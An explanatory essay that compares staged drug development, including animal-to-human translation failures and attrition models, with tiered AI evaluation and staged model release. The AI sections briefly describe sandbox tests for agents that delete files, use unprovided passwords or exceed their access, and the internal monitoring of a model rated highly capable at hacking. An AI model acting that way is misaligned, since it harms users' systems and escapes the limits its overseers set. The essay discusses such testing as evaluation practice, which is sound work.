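# Staged Drug Testing and What It Suggests for Tiered AI Evaluation

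## What are the stages of drug testing, and what are the comparable stages for AI?

Before doctors may prescribe a new drug, researchers test the compound in stages, first on cells and animals, then on small groups of people, and finally on large ones. After each stage, the company or a government regulator decides whether the work continues. This order protects people because few of them take a compound while researchers still know little about it, and it saves money because only compounds that pass the cheap tests go on to the expensive ones. AI companies now test new models in a broadly similar order, starting with exam-like tests, then trial runs in closed computing environments, then release to gradually larger groups of users.

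The stages of drug testing are older and more firmly established than those for AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them. *The Drug Development Process*, published by the FDA, lists them in order as laboratory and animal work, trials in people, FDA review, and monitoring of drugs on sale. It helps to follow one imaginary candidate through each set of stages.

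### From compound to medicine

Suppose a company wants a pill that slows kidney scarring in long-term kidney disease. Its researchers would usually start with a target, most often a protein whose activity the drug should change. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes how researchers gather genetic or biochemical evidence linking the protein to the disease, screen large collections of molecules for any that bind to it, and then adjust the best ones to bind more tightly, dissolve better and avoid affecting other proteins. Some laboratories start without a target and look for molecules that produce the desired change in diseased cells or tissue, which *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* describes as phenotypic screening. According to *Label-free drug discovery*, a typical screening campaign yields tens of thousands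 of hits, and about one hundred molecules go on to animal testing.

A hit in a screen shows little more than that the compound binds to a protein. Researchers then test the compound on kidney cells in a dish to learn whether it gets into them and reduces the scar material they make without killing them. Compounds that succeed move on to animal tests.

In an efficacy study, the researchers damage the kidneys of mice, give half the mice the compound and compare the scarring. In a toxicity study, they give rising doses to animals, normally one rodent and one non-rodent species, and look for harm. *Pre-Clinical Research*, from an older FDA handbook, lists what else a company must find out: whether the compound damages genes, how the body absorbs it, what the body breaks it down into, whether those products are toxic and how fast they leave the body.

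Toxicity studies generally have to follow stricter rules than efficacy studies. According to the FDA's *Step 2*, preclinical laboratory studies must follow "good laboratory practice", a set of minimum rules on staff, equipment and written protocols. But the NIH Clinical Center, the US government's research hospital, notes that studies of a drug's intended effect generally take place earlier, during discovery, and outside those rules.

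Preclinical testing consists of the tests on cells, tissues, computer models and animals that come before a person takes the drug. Its main objective is to find a safe starting dose for the first human study, according to *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

The company then asks the FDA for permission by sending its animal data, manufacturing details and plan for the first trials. The agency has 30 days to respond. The FDA's *Step 3* explains that reviewers can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, if the volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the application lacks enough information about the risks. Holds are rare; more often the reviewers send comments and the trial goes ahead.

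Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, for several months. Doctors measure how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are, and use the results to set the dose for Phase 2. In Phase 2, as many as several hundred patients with kidney disease take the drug for between several months and two years. The FDA says these trials are too small to establish whether the pill works, but that they add safety data and help researchers frame the questions for Phase 3. Only about a third of drugs in Phase 2 move on to Phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and compares those who take the pill with a control group. Phase 3 supplies the main evidence of benefit and most of the safety data.

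The company then uses those results to apply to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers examine the whole application and approve or refuse it. It is less clear than it used to be how many large trials the application must include. In the FDA's guide for the public, the number is still two. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague announced in a medical journal that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. A later RAPS headline, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, suggests that the requirement is still unsettled.

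Testing continues after approval. Phase 4 studies follow several thousand patients who take the drug in ordinary care, and the FDA can act on the findings.

### From trained model to public release

Suppose a developer has trained a language model, a program that produces text and computer code in response to written requests, and wants to sell it as an office assistant. The developer first runs capability tests, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks given to the model without real users or surroundings. They include exam questions, programming problems, and requests that the model should refuse.

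OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing document published with a model the company released that September, has many examples. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a fixed list of hostile prompts and counted the refusals. It ran the test without the finished product's added filters, so the score measures the model alone. Another set of prompts came from difficult real conversations. OpenAI warned that the error rates on this set do not represent average use, because it had picked cases that earlier models handled badly.

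A capability test often leads to a decision about safeguards. OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, meaning it could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A comparable finding about a drug compound, such as that it was too potent or too toxic, would probably have ended its development, whereas OpenAI responded by encrypting Astra's files and monitoring the model's work even inside the company.

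The office assistant will do more than answer questions, so the developer next tests it as an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. These tests take place in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment where the agent can't affect real systems. A tester might copy a company's mailbox and code into the sandbox, ask the agent to fix a fault, and watch whether it deletes files or uses a password that nobody gave it. OpenAI ran similar tests in realistic browsing and office environments, looking for unauthorised transactions, lost data and excessive access. At this stage, the developer decides whether anybody may use the model for real work. OpenAI made some of its tests for Astra "blocking", meaning that the model had to pass them before staff could use it.

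The next stage is staged deployment, in which developers release a model to widening groups of users and monitor it before each expansion. OpenAI first put Astra into restricted internal use, then gave it to more of its staff as a coding agent. Outside the company, Astra went first to a limited group of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users (The Next Web, 2026). A drug, by contrast, takes years to get from its first hundred volunteers to its first few thousand patients. Developers also stage releases by ability. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards.

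At most of these points, the developer decides whether to continue. The drug system uses approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can forbid the next step based on the results. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for the most capable AI models.

| What the testers want to know | Drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have the basic effect or skill? | Screens and cell tests | Capability tests |
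| How does it behave in a stand-in for the real setting? | Efficacy and toxicity studies in animals | Agent tests in a sandbox |
| What happens when a few people first use it? | Phases 1 and 2 | Restricted use by staff and selected outsiders |
| Does it do more good than harm in a large group? | Phase 3, then regulatory review | Wider release, with no standard controlled trial |
| What appears only in general use? | Phase 4 and safety monitoring | Monitoring after general release |

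The fourth row is the weakest match. Widening access to a model produces more users and more incident reports, but it does not by itself produce a control group, partly for practical reasons. *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* points out that researchers studying decision software in a busy clinic generally cannot keep doctors from knowing who has it, and that the software also affects patients in the comparison group. Most such studies therefore compare the clinic before and after the software is introduced, so their results can also reflect other changes over that period.

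*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (Begoli, Bridges and colleagues, 2021) lines up the two series differently from the table, mapping the trial phases onto AI tools that defend computer networks. Phase 1 is a review of the design with small tests, Phase 2 is a larger test in a controlled environment, Phase 3 is a large test in an imitation of a working network, and Phase 4 is monitored use with the option of a recall. Under this plan, a tool could pass Phase 3 before any real user had tried it, which is nearly the opposite of what the term means for a drug. The team had tested security products on 100,000 files and run hundreds of simulated attacks on an emulated network, but had not yet completed a pilot under real conditions.

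### Three schemes for AI, and no standard one

Other groups have drawn up stages without starting from drugs, and they disagree about what the stages are for.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of testing. In model testing, a short script of prompts checks whether an application does what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people simply use it, and researchers study what information they encounter and what they intend to do with it. Every application had to go through all three levels, so a poor result at one level did not keep it out of the next.

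Seven applications from five organisations took part in the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. One task was to discuss a television series without giving away later episodes, a harmless substitute for guarding dangerous information. Another was to plan meals around a user's diet. NIST (2025) published example results with the report, including a score from 0 to 10 for the risk that an application fails to do what its intended use requires. Based only on trained annotators' judgments, the television application's risk score rose from 2.29 in model testing to 3.58 in field testing, where ordinary people used it. The meal planner's score fell from 6.30 to 3.56. These are single applications, and the meal planner's script had only eight prompts, so the results are weak evidence about AI in general, but they do show that a scripted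 test can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, sets out a four-level framework for evaluating AI products in poorer countries, such as tutors and health helplines. The levels cover whether the system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves an outcome such as learning, health or income. The original version, *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, illustrates the first level with a helpline for pregnant women. Evaluators write ideal answers to typical messages and score the AI's replies against them. When a caller reported headache, vomiting and blurred vision, the AI passed her to a nurse, and its reply scored 93%. It told another caller, who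 was upset by her mother-in-law, that her concern was not medical, and that reply scored 67%.

This scheme does have an order. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to ask for first-level results before paying for a study of outcomes, since an unreliable system is unlikely to help anyone. The fourth level is also the closest of any in the three schemes to a Phase 3 trial. In the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, for example, researchers ran a randomised evaluation of Letrus, a platform that gives students feedback on their essays, and found that its users scored higher on national writing tests than students without it.

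Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them Google employees, published *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* in November 2026. They divide the life of a health AI system into three phases: development of the base model, development of a product from it, and monitoring after release. They say the phases are not a rigid sequence. Evaluators use the same three methods in each phase: questions with fixed answers, a second AI model that grades free-text replies, and expert review. "Silent" trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts come towards the end of product development. The clinical and development teams set the pass marks for each product.

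So "the model passed its tests" is much less informative than "the drug passed Phase 2". A reader would still need to know which tests the model passed, whose scheme they belonged to, and whether a failure would have stopped anything.

### Wrong answers, and why early tests give them

A false pass occurs when a drug or model passes a test and then fails, or does harm, at a later stage. For example, the kidney pill might heal mice but do nothing for patients, or the office assistant might behave well in the sandbox and then delete a customer's files. A false alarm occurs when a test rejects a drug or model that would have been safe or useful. False alarms are much harder to notice, because a false pass tends to come to light in a failed trial or an injured patient, while a company that drops a compound because it sickened rats will probably never learn whether people would have tolerated it.

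Either error can come from a badly run study or from a well-run study of the wrong thing. A study has internal validity if its design supports its conclusion about the thing it studied. A mouse study lacks internal validity if the researchers put the healthier mice in the treated group, because the result is then unreliable even for mice. A study has external validity if its conclusion also holds in other settings, especially real use. A faultless mouse experiment can still lack external validity. AI tests run into both problems. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that test questions sometimes slip into a model's training text, so a high score may reflect memory rather than medical reasoning, which is a failure of internal validity. They add that exam questions lack the complexity of real exchanges with patients, which limits external validity even when no questions have leaked.

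Better technique can fix much of the first problem, but every cheap test has the second, because its designers made it cheap by leaving things out. Cells in a dish are cheap partly because they have no liver to break down the compound and no second illness that requires other drugs. A mouse has a liver, but its kidney disease comes from damage a researcher did a few weeks earlier, while the patient's developed over decades. An exam question is quick to mark because its author has already picked out the relevant facts and allowed only one right answer, which a frightened person typing at night doesn't do. Putting everything back would turn the test into the final trial, with the same cost and risk to people.

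Early tests are also small, so they can easily miss rare side effects. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, the chance that none of 100 Phase 1 volunteers suffers it is about 90% (0.999^100). Among 3,000 people, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. But a larger sample can't reveal what a test doesn't cover. A laboratory that runs ten times as many tests on the same kidney cells still learns nothing about what a liver will do to the compound.

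## How often do drugs that succeed in animals fail in people, and why?

About one in twenty therapies tested in animals is eventually approved for use in people. This figure comes from *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 122 reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Its main figures cover only the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old, so that slow projects had time to advance. Half of these therapies had reached a human study of some kind, 40% had reached a randomised trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment), and 5% had been approved. The median time was five years for those that reached a human study and ten years for those that were approved.

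The 5% approval rate depends on which therapies were counted. More than half of the sample, 166 therapies, was for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only about 1% of those won approval, compared with roughly 10% of the rest. The rate for cancer was 20%, but that was only three of 15 therapies. The team also counted every therapy tested in animals, whether or not it worked in them. In 49 cases the first animal study appeared after the first human trial, so it can't have been the reason for the trial. The sample came from reviews of how well animal results carry over to people, and Ineichen and colleagues suspect such reviews are more common in fields that have some successes to report; if so, the true rate is lower.

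The same paper also reports a much more encouraging figure, an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 well-studied therapies, the team compared the share of animal studies with a positive result to the share of clinical studies with one, then averaged the ratios. The result doesn't mean that 86% of the drugs that worked in animals worked in people. Suppose 90% of the mouse studies of one drug are positive but only 45% of its human studies are, while a second drug has 45% in mice and 90% in people. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average to 1 on the scale that such analyses use. That would count as perfect concordance, even though the mouse studies ranked the two drugs in the wrong order. The 86% therefore doesn't measure the predictive validity that a drug company needs from an animal test, meaning how closely the test's ranking of candidates matches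 their ranking on the outcome that matters.

The underlying counts are more useful. Of 1,496 animal studies of these therapies, 79% were positive. The share fell to 62% of 515 clinical studies and 50% of 220 randomised trials, so the results got worse as the tests got stricter. Even the clinical shares may be too high, because the team relied on the conclusions of the people who ran each study.

Few studies compare animal and human results treatment by treatment, and those that do are small. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) describes one that covered six treatments and found agreement for three. The agreement rates it collected from the whole literature ranged from 0 to 100%.

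Companies usually count from a later starting point, the first human trial. Attrition, the share of candidates that drop out between one stage of testing and a later one, has stayed near 90% between Phase 1 and approval for most of the past six decades. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered 60 estimates from 25 publications. (NAMs, or "new approach methodologies", are tests that do without animals.) Average attrition was 89.7% in the 1960s, fell to 79.5% in the 1980s and rose to 90.8% in the 2010s. Their own data end in 2017, but they cite industry reports of 93.3% attrition by 2023, a success rate of about 7%. They also cite an analysis of 18 leading companies with a success rate of 14.3% between 2006 and 2022, and suggest that the choice of companies and the types of drug explain some of the gap. The figures from Ineichen and colleagues fit this range.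 If half of all therapies are tested in people and 5% are approved, about one in ten of those tested in people is approved.

The worst figures are for acute injuries such as burns, head trauma and spinal cord damage. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,257 studies in rats, mice and other small animals, published between 1990 and 2010. A fifth of the studies, 251, led to human trials for the same or a related use, and the team could trace the later history of 83 drugs from this group. Only three of the 83 (3.6%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 10%) won approval as the first of their kind for the injury treated in the animals. Another 29 had approval for some other condition, and 15 failed outright in trials. All 83 had already reached human trials, so the share approved among all drugs tested in injured animals must be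 lower.

The therapies that went into trials most often did no better than the rest. For minocycline (an antibiotic), erythropoietin (a hormone), progesterone and cooling of the body, at least half of the rodent studies led to human trials, and all four therapies then failed or gave inconclusive results. The sample included 12 rodent studies of progesterone for brain injury, but two large trials, with 882 and 1,195 patients, found no benefit over a placebo. Entwistle and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that many positive rodent papers may have been a warning sign, but the evidence for that is thin. If every therapy had a 3.6% chance of success, four picked at random would all fail about 86% of the time (0.964^4), so the four failures are roughly what one would expect if popularity among rodent researchers made no difference.

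### The dispute over cause

Most candidates fail, and nobody in the debate denies it. The disagreement is over how much of the blame belongs to the animals.

Filipova and colleagues also collected the recorded reasons for dropping drugs during human trials. Across 36 datasets from 1963 to 2016, an average of 77% of failures were for reasons they class as biological, mostly poor efficacy or safety, but also problems with how the body absorbs and handles the drug. The rest were for commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Companies check all of these biological properties in animals before human trials, so the team argues that animal tests don't predict them well enough. A workshop report from the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences (2026) similarly attributes attrition of about 90% largely to laboratory models that lack the complexity of disease in patients.

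Several members of Filipova's team work for groups that campaign against animal experiments or for companies that develop alternatives. They disclosed this and registered their methods in advance. A bigger weakness is that their average gives a dataset with eight failures the same weight as one with 503, and some of the datasets probably overlap. Other tallies differ in the details. *From vivarium to NAM-centred laboratory*, a guide for laboratories moving away from animals, attributes only about 10% of failures to commercial and strategic reasons, and in both tallies the recorded reason is usually biological.

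In a letter to the journal, a Dr Groenen challenged the inference from that record. In their published reply, *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) say Groenen accused them of confusing where a drug fails with the cause of its failure. If the imaginary kidney pill from the previous section did nothing for patients in Phase 2, the company would record "lack of efficacy", which counts as a biological reason. But the company might have picked a protein that matters little in human kidney disease, enrolled patients whose kidneys were already too scarred, or set the dose too low. Groenen attributes most efficacy failures to such decisions, and describes the steady failure rate as an "economic equilibrium" in which companies abandon doubtful projects early, regulators raise their standards and the remaining diseases are harder to treat.

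A change in why drugs fail fits Groenen's account. Problems with how the body handles a drug caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but less than 10% by 2000. Yet by Filipova's own figures, overall attrition was slightly higher in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Companies may have solved one problem only for the same drugs to fail for another reason, though the analysts who first reported the drop offered this only as a possibility.

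In their reply, Filipova and colleagues concede that the 77% describes only reported reasons and that they never measured how well any animal test predicts human results. They also say they do not claim that animal models are the root cause of attrition. But they don't accept Groenen's alternative, that poor decisions lay behind the efficacy failures. The studies cited in the letter also just sort failures into categories (one has 57% for efficacy, 17% for safety and 22% for commercial reasons), so they can't establish that cause. Groenen had also objected that the data leave out every drug that animal tests stopped. Filipova and colleagues grant this but point out that nobody knows how those drugs would have done in people, so their absence is no evidence that the animal tests sorted them correctly.

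The drug company AstraZeneca's success rate rose from 4% to 19% after it overhauled its research, which gives both sides some support. The company changed how it chose targets, doses and patients, which supports Groenen. But it also changed its laboratory methods and introduced tests on human tissue, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

This evidence doesn't favour either side, because a company would write down "lack of efficacy" whether the mouse results were misleading or its own trial was badly planned. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, favours replacing animal tests but warns against reading the 5% approval rate as a direct measure of their failure, since a therapy can also miss approval because of a lack of money, manufacturing problems or a weak trial. Sueur still counts a drug that proves ineffective in people as a failed prediction, because an animal study had indicated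 that it would work. That seems too quick, because the mouse study may have been right about the drug if the mice got an effective dose and the patients didn't.

Looking at how researchers ran the animal studies is a better way to find causes. According to *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, some human trials were too small or treated patients too late, but the animal research also has problems. Some experiments are badly run, disappointing results often go unpublished, and some animals have a disease too unlike the human one.

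### Weak studies and unpublished results

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The standard laboratory animal for studying it, the SOD1 mouse, carries 23 copies of a faulty human gene, becomes paralysed and dies at about 134 days old. By 2008 at least 50 publications had described treatments that made these mice live longer. Only one drug, riluzole, had helped patients, and it adds perhaps two months of life.

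Scott, Kranz and colleagues spent five years at the ALS Therapy Development Institute in Massachusetts testing more than 70 drugs on 18,000 mice with a faulty gene that causes ALS, as they report in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model* (2008). No drug made a significant difference in any of the 221 studies. They had expected to reproduce at least some of the published successes, so they went through their records of 5,429 mice to find out why they hadn't. About 10% of the animals had died of something other than ALS, such as an infection or an injury from an injection. Another 2.6% had fewer copies of the faulty gene and lived to about 195 days on average. Littermates tended to die at similar ages, and females outlived males by about four days.

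In a small study, accidents like these can look like a drug effect. If two of the long-lived mice happen to be in a treated group of seven, the group's average lifespan rises by about 13% even if the drug does nothing.

To measure the problem, the team had a computer draw untreated mice at random from the records, label some "treatment" and others "control", and compare their lifespans, repeating this thousands of times. With four mice per group and no exclusions, the two groups' lifespans differed by more than 5% in 58% of the runs. Excluding irrelevant deaths and mice with too few gene copies lowered that to 36%, and matching the groups by litter and sex lowered it to 30%. With the exclusions and at least 24 mice per group, the false effects almost disappeared. Most of the published studies had used five to ten mice per group. Of the 81 published effects the team examined, 69 were small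 enough for chance differences like these to explain.

The team then retested several of the best-known drugs in larger, matched groups.

| Drug | Mice per group, published study | Published gain in lifespan | Mice per group, retest | Gain in retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 24–28 | 49.0% | 40 | 1.9% |
| Celecoxib | 27–28 | 25.0% | 90 | 0.5% |
| Creatine | 12 | 19.8% | 40 | 0.7% |
| Minocycline | 7 | 15.8% | 48 | −0.6% |
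| Ceftriaxone | 20 | 10.7% | 63 | 1.0% |
| Riluzole | 8 | 10.4% | 40 | 2.0% |

None of the retest differences was statistically significant, not even for riluzole. By the time of the retests, celecoxib, creatine and minocycline had already failed in human trials, which began partly because of results like those in the third column.

Lithium followed a similar course soon afterwards. One group reported that it helped both SOD1 mice and patients with ALS. In *No Benefit from Chronic Lithium Dosing* (2009), Gill, Kidd and colleagues repeated the mouse experiment with 27 or 28 animals per group, matched by litter and sex. The investigators didn't know which mice had received the drug. Lithium showed no benefit in these mice or in three larger human trials.

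Noise alone should make useless drugs look harmful as often as helpful, but selective publication keeps the harmful-looking results out of the literature. If 20 laboratories each compared four mice given the same useless drug with four untreated ones, with no exclusions, the 58% figure implies that about 12 would see a gap in survival of more than 5%. In about six of those, the treated mice would have lived longer. If only those six laboratories published, a reader would find six independent studies reporting that the useless drug works.

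Statisticians can sometimes detect the missing papers. Results from small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, so if a review finds many small studies with favorable results and few with unfavorable ones, some of the unfavorable ones were probably never published. *A combined pre-clinical meta-analysis and randomized confirmatory trial approach* reports that several small studies with unfavorable results seemed to be missing from mouse research on NOX2, an enzyme that may worsen strokes. Their absence would make the enzyme look more important than it is. Only 31% of the published studies reported that the person measuring the brain damage did not know which group each mouse was in, and only 15% reported assigning mice to groups at random. These findings cover only one enzyme, so they don't show how much selective publication distorts animal research as a whole.

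The design faults, at least, are widespread. Entwistle and colleagues judged the randomisation adequate in 18% of their 1,257 injury studies, and in 34% they could be confident that whoever assessed the results didn't know which treatment each animal had received. There has been some improvement over time. They cite a Danish survey in which the share of animal studies reporting randomisation rose from 24% in 2009 to 41% in 2018. Of the 34 stroke studies in *A meta-analysis of animal studies evaluating the effect of hydrogen sulfide*, most of them from 2015 or later, 65% reported randomisation and half reported a blinded assessment.

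Stroke research has produced larger failures than ALS research. NXY-059 was meant to trap free radicals, reactive molecules that can damage the brain after a stroke, and it looked very promising in animals. In the SAINT II trial, 3,306 patients began treatment within six hours of their stroke. After 90 days, those who got the drug did no better in disability or neurological symptoms than those who didn't. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* uses the case to argue for independent confirmation of early results, but cautions that the trial ruled out only one combination of molecule, dose, timing and patients, and left open whether free radicals matter in stroke.

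So we can't tell from SAINT II alone whether weak animal studies were to blame. Ineichen and colleagues summarise a wider comparison of 37 stroke treatments, covering 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 Phase 3 trials. The benefit shrank from the animal studies to the early trials, and again from the early trials to Phase 3. The researchers who made the comparison blamed missing randomisation and blinding, studies that were too small, and different outcome measures in animals and people. Better technique would not fix the mismatch in outcome measures.

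### Sound studies of the wrong animals

A laboratory can randomise its rats, blind its staff and publish all its results, yet still learn little about patients. Ineichen and colleagues found this criticism in many of the reviews they pooled. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while stroke patients tend to be old and have several other illnesses. In cardiac arrest studies, animals typically got the drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, compared with about 19.4 minutes for human patients.

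The injury in an animal study may be in a different place from the injury in many patients. According to Entwistle and colleagues, researchers bruise the cord at chest level in more than 80% of animal studies of spinal cord injury, although about half of human cases involve the neck.

Some differences between animal and human results come from the species, and changing the protocol won't remove them. Filipova and colleagues give the example of moxonidine. When a person swallows the drug, 88% of it reaches the bloodstream, compared with 5% in a rat. A company that calculated a human dose from rat data without knowing this would be far off.

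Animal tests can also mislead because the animal's illness differs from the one most patients have. Mutations in SOD1 cause only about 3% of ALS cases, so even a perfect SOD1 mouse might be a poor guide to the other 97%. A newer ALS mouse, with a fault in a gene called TDP43, at first seemed to reproduce the main features of the illness. But when researchers at the ALS Therapy Development Institute examined the animals closely, they found that the mice had only mild muscle weakness and were dying of blocked bowels. A drug might have prolonged their lives by helping the gut without doing anything for ALS, and randomising the experiment would not have revealed this.

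Researchers can fix some of these problems by using older animals, treating them later and injuring the neck instead of the chest. But in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* (2018), Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga argued that such changes will never be enough and that most animal models are "bound to fail". Ritskes-Hoitinga is also one of Filipova's co-authors. Two critics, Steckler and Macleod, questioned in a blog post for BMJ Open Science whether animal studies had really failed. In their *Response* (2019), Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga stated their claim more precisely. They said that some problems of external validity can be solved, but that the differences between species will always remain and will always make the results unreliable.

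Species differences don't seem to always stop drugs that work in animals from working in people. Ineichen and colleagues mention two multiple sclerosis drugs, mitoxantrone and glatiramer acetate, that came at least partly from animal studies. A more defensible version of the argument is that nobody can tell in advance which differences will matter for a new drug, so even a good result in a well-run animal study always leaves some doubt that only a human trial can settle.

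### Why better studies find smaller effects

Sueur read 86 works that cite the 5% figure and found several reporting that effects get smaller when researchers make animal studies more rigorous. MacLellan and Lalu saw this in studies designed to apply more widely, and Rotter and colleagues saw it when several laboratories ran the same experiment. Ineichen and colleagues mention it in research on a virus that attacks tumours. Sueur concludes that poor quality can't be the main reason animal results fail to hold in people, because if it were, better studies should translate better, but instead their effects shrink.

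A smaller effect in an animal study can be a more accurate one. If a drug is useless, a good study should find an effect close to zero, and a company that sees that result can avoid a trial in people. Effects can also shrink when researchers switch from young, healthy rats to old, sick ones, because the drug may really work less well in them. The smaller figure is then a better forecast for old, sick patients.

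The pattern is also not uniform. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* combines 31 reviews with 7,339 comparisons between treated and untreated animals. In one of those reviews, on stem cells for spinal cord injury, randomisation and blinding were associated with differences in opposite directions.

The shrinking does establish that many published effects are too large, which can cause problems even when a drug works. A company that plans its human trial around a 20% benefit will recruit far too few patients if the real benefit is 5%, since detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many people. A useful drug could then fail in Phase 2 because a mouse study exaggerated its benefit.

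The ALS retests only partly show whether rigorous animal studies also predict human results better. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline failed both in the careful mouse experiments and in patients, so doing careful experiments earlier might have prevented three failed trials. But more than 70 drugs had failed in that laboratory, and a test that rejects every drug would be right about these three even if it couldn't identify a useful one. Scott and colleagues themselves suggest that, because these mice carry 23 copies of the faulty gene, their disease may be so aggressive that only a drug that directly blocks the gene's product could prolong their lives.

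To find out, researchers would need to run drugs that work in people through the same rigorous test and see whether they do better than drugs that failed in people. Ineichen and colleagues cite some evidence that drugs which work across varied laboratory conditions do better in patients. But the fields with the worst records have hardly any successful drugs to use for comparison. In 2008, ALS researchers had only riluzole, whose benefit in people is so modest that it took thousands of patients to detect. Scott and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting even a 3% gain in lifespan would take more than 200 mice per group.

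## How do errors in early tests add up across stages?

A test that rejects almost every drug, as the ALS mouse experiments did, helps a company only if it rejects bad drugs more often than good ones. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) presents a mathematical model of drug research built around that difference. In the model, the errors of successive tests multiply, and small differences in a test's quality matter much more than most researchers expect.

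### The stage formula

The model starts with a large pool of candidates. A few are good, meaning that a regulator would approve them if the company developed them properly, and the rest are bad. Each stage has a true positive rate, which is the share of good candidates that pass, and a false positive rate, which is the share of bad candidates that pass. The formula for a single stage is:

ratio of good to bad after the stage = ratio before the stage × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

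Suppose a company starts with one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones. The table uses made-up rates to follow about a million candidates through three stages.

| Stage | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Good left | Bad left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Discovery | 50% | 5% | 500 | 50,000 |
| Preclinical tests | 60% | 20% | 300 | 10,000 |
| Human trials | 80% | 10% | 240 | 1,000 |

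Discovery multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by 10, preclinical testing by 3 and the trials by 8, for a combined factor of 240. At the end there are 240 good candidates for every 1,000 bad ones, so about 19% of the survivors are good.

If the preclinical tests get worse and let through 40% of the bad candidates instead of 20%, twice as many bad candidates enter the trials and twice as many pass them. Only about 11% of the candidates that pass are then good. The company might not notice, because the pass rate in the trials falls only from 12% to 11%.

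Doubling the false positive rate in discovery would have had the same effect on the survivors, so researchers can't tell from the final result which stage got worse. This is one reason failure rates alone can't settle the dispute with Groenen over how much animal tests are to blame. Filipova and colleagues do accept that researchers should evaluate the whole preclinical process, not only the animal tests.

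The share of candidates that drop out is a poor measure of how good the tests are. Attrition of about 90%, as in real drug development, is compatible with both very good tests and worthless ones. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, modelled four stages, from preclinical tests to approval, with pass rates of 69%, 54%, 34% and 61%, so about 92% of candidates drop out. At the start, a candidate has roughly a 5% chance of earning more than other investments would. If the tests are reasonably informative, the chance rises to 38% for a candidate that passes all four. If the tests have no predictive validity, the chance stays at 5%, although just as many candidates drop out.

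### Why a slightly better test is worth so much

The two rates in the formula depend partly on where the company sets the pass mark. Scannell and Bosley describe the quality of the test itself by its predictive validity, which they express as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results in people. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates in the right order, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance.

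*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a later paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, works through a case in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company picks the top scorer out of 10,000. If the test has a predictive validity of 0.4, the top scorer has about a 5% chance of being good. With a validity of 0.5, the chance is about 10%. To reach 10% with the first test, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates.

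The top score rises very slowly as the pool grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 candidates typically scores nearly 4 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average. Its expected result in people is that score multiplied by the test's validity, so about 1.5 standard deviations above average with the weaker test and 1.9 with the better one. A good drug needs about 3.1, so most top scorers still fail. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the top score by about 0.5, and with the weaker test that adds only 0.2 to the expected result in people. Raising the validity by 0.1 adds about 0.4.

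Testing more candidates helps even less when the test is poor. On the same assumptions, raising the test's validity from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the top scorer's chance of being good from about 1% to about 2%. Testing 100 times as many candidates instead would raise it to only about 1.5%.

A company could easily miss an improvement this valuable. Scannell and colleagues point out that distinguishing confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 would take results from hundreds of candidates. Managers tend to focus instead on the cost of running a test and the number of compounds it can handle per week, because these are much easier to measure.

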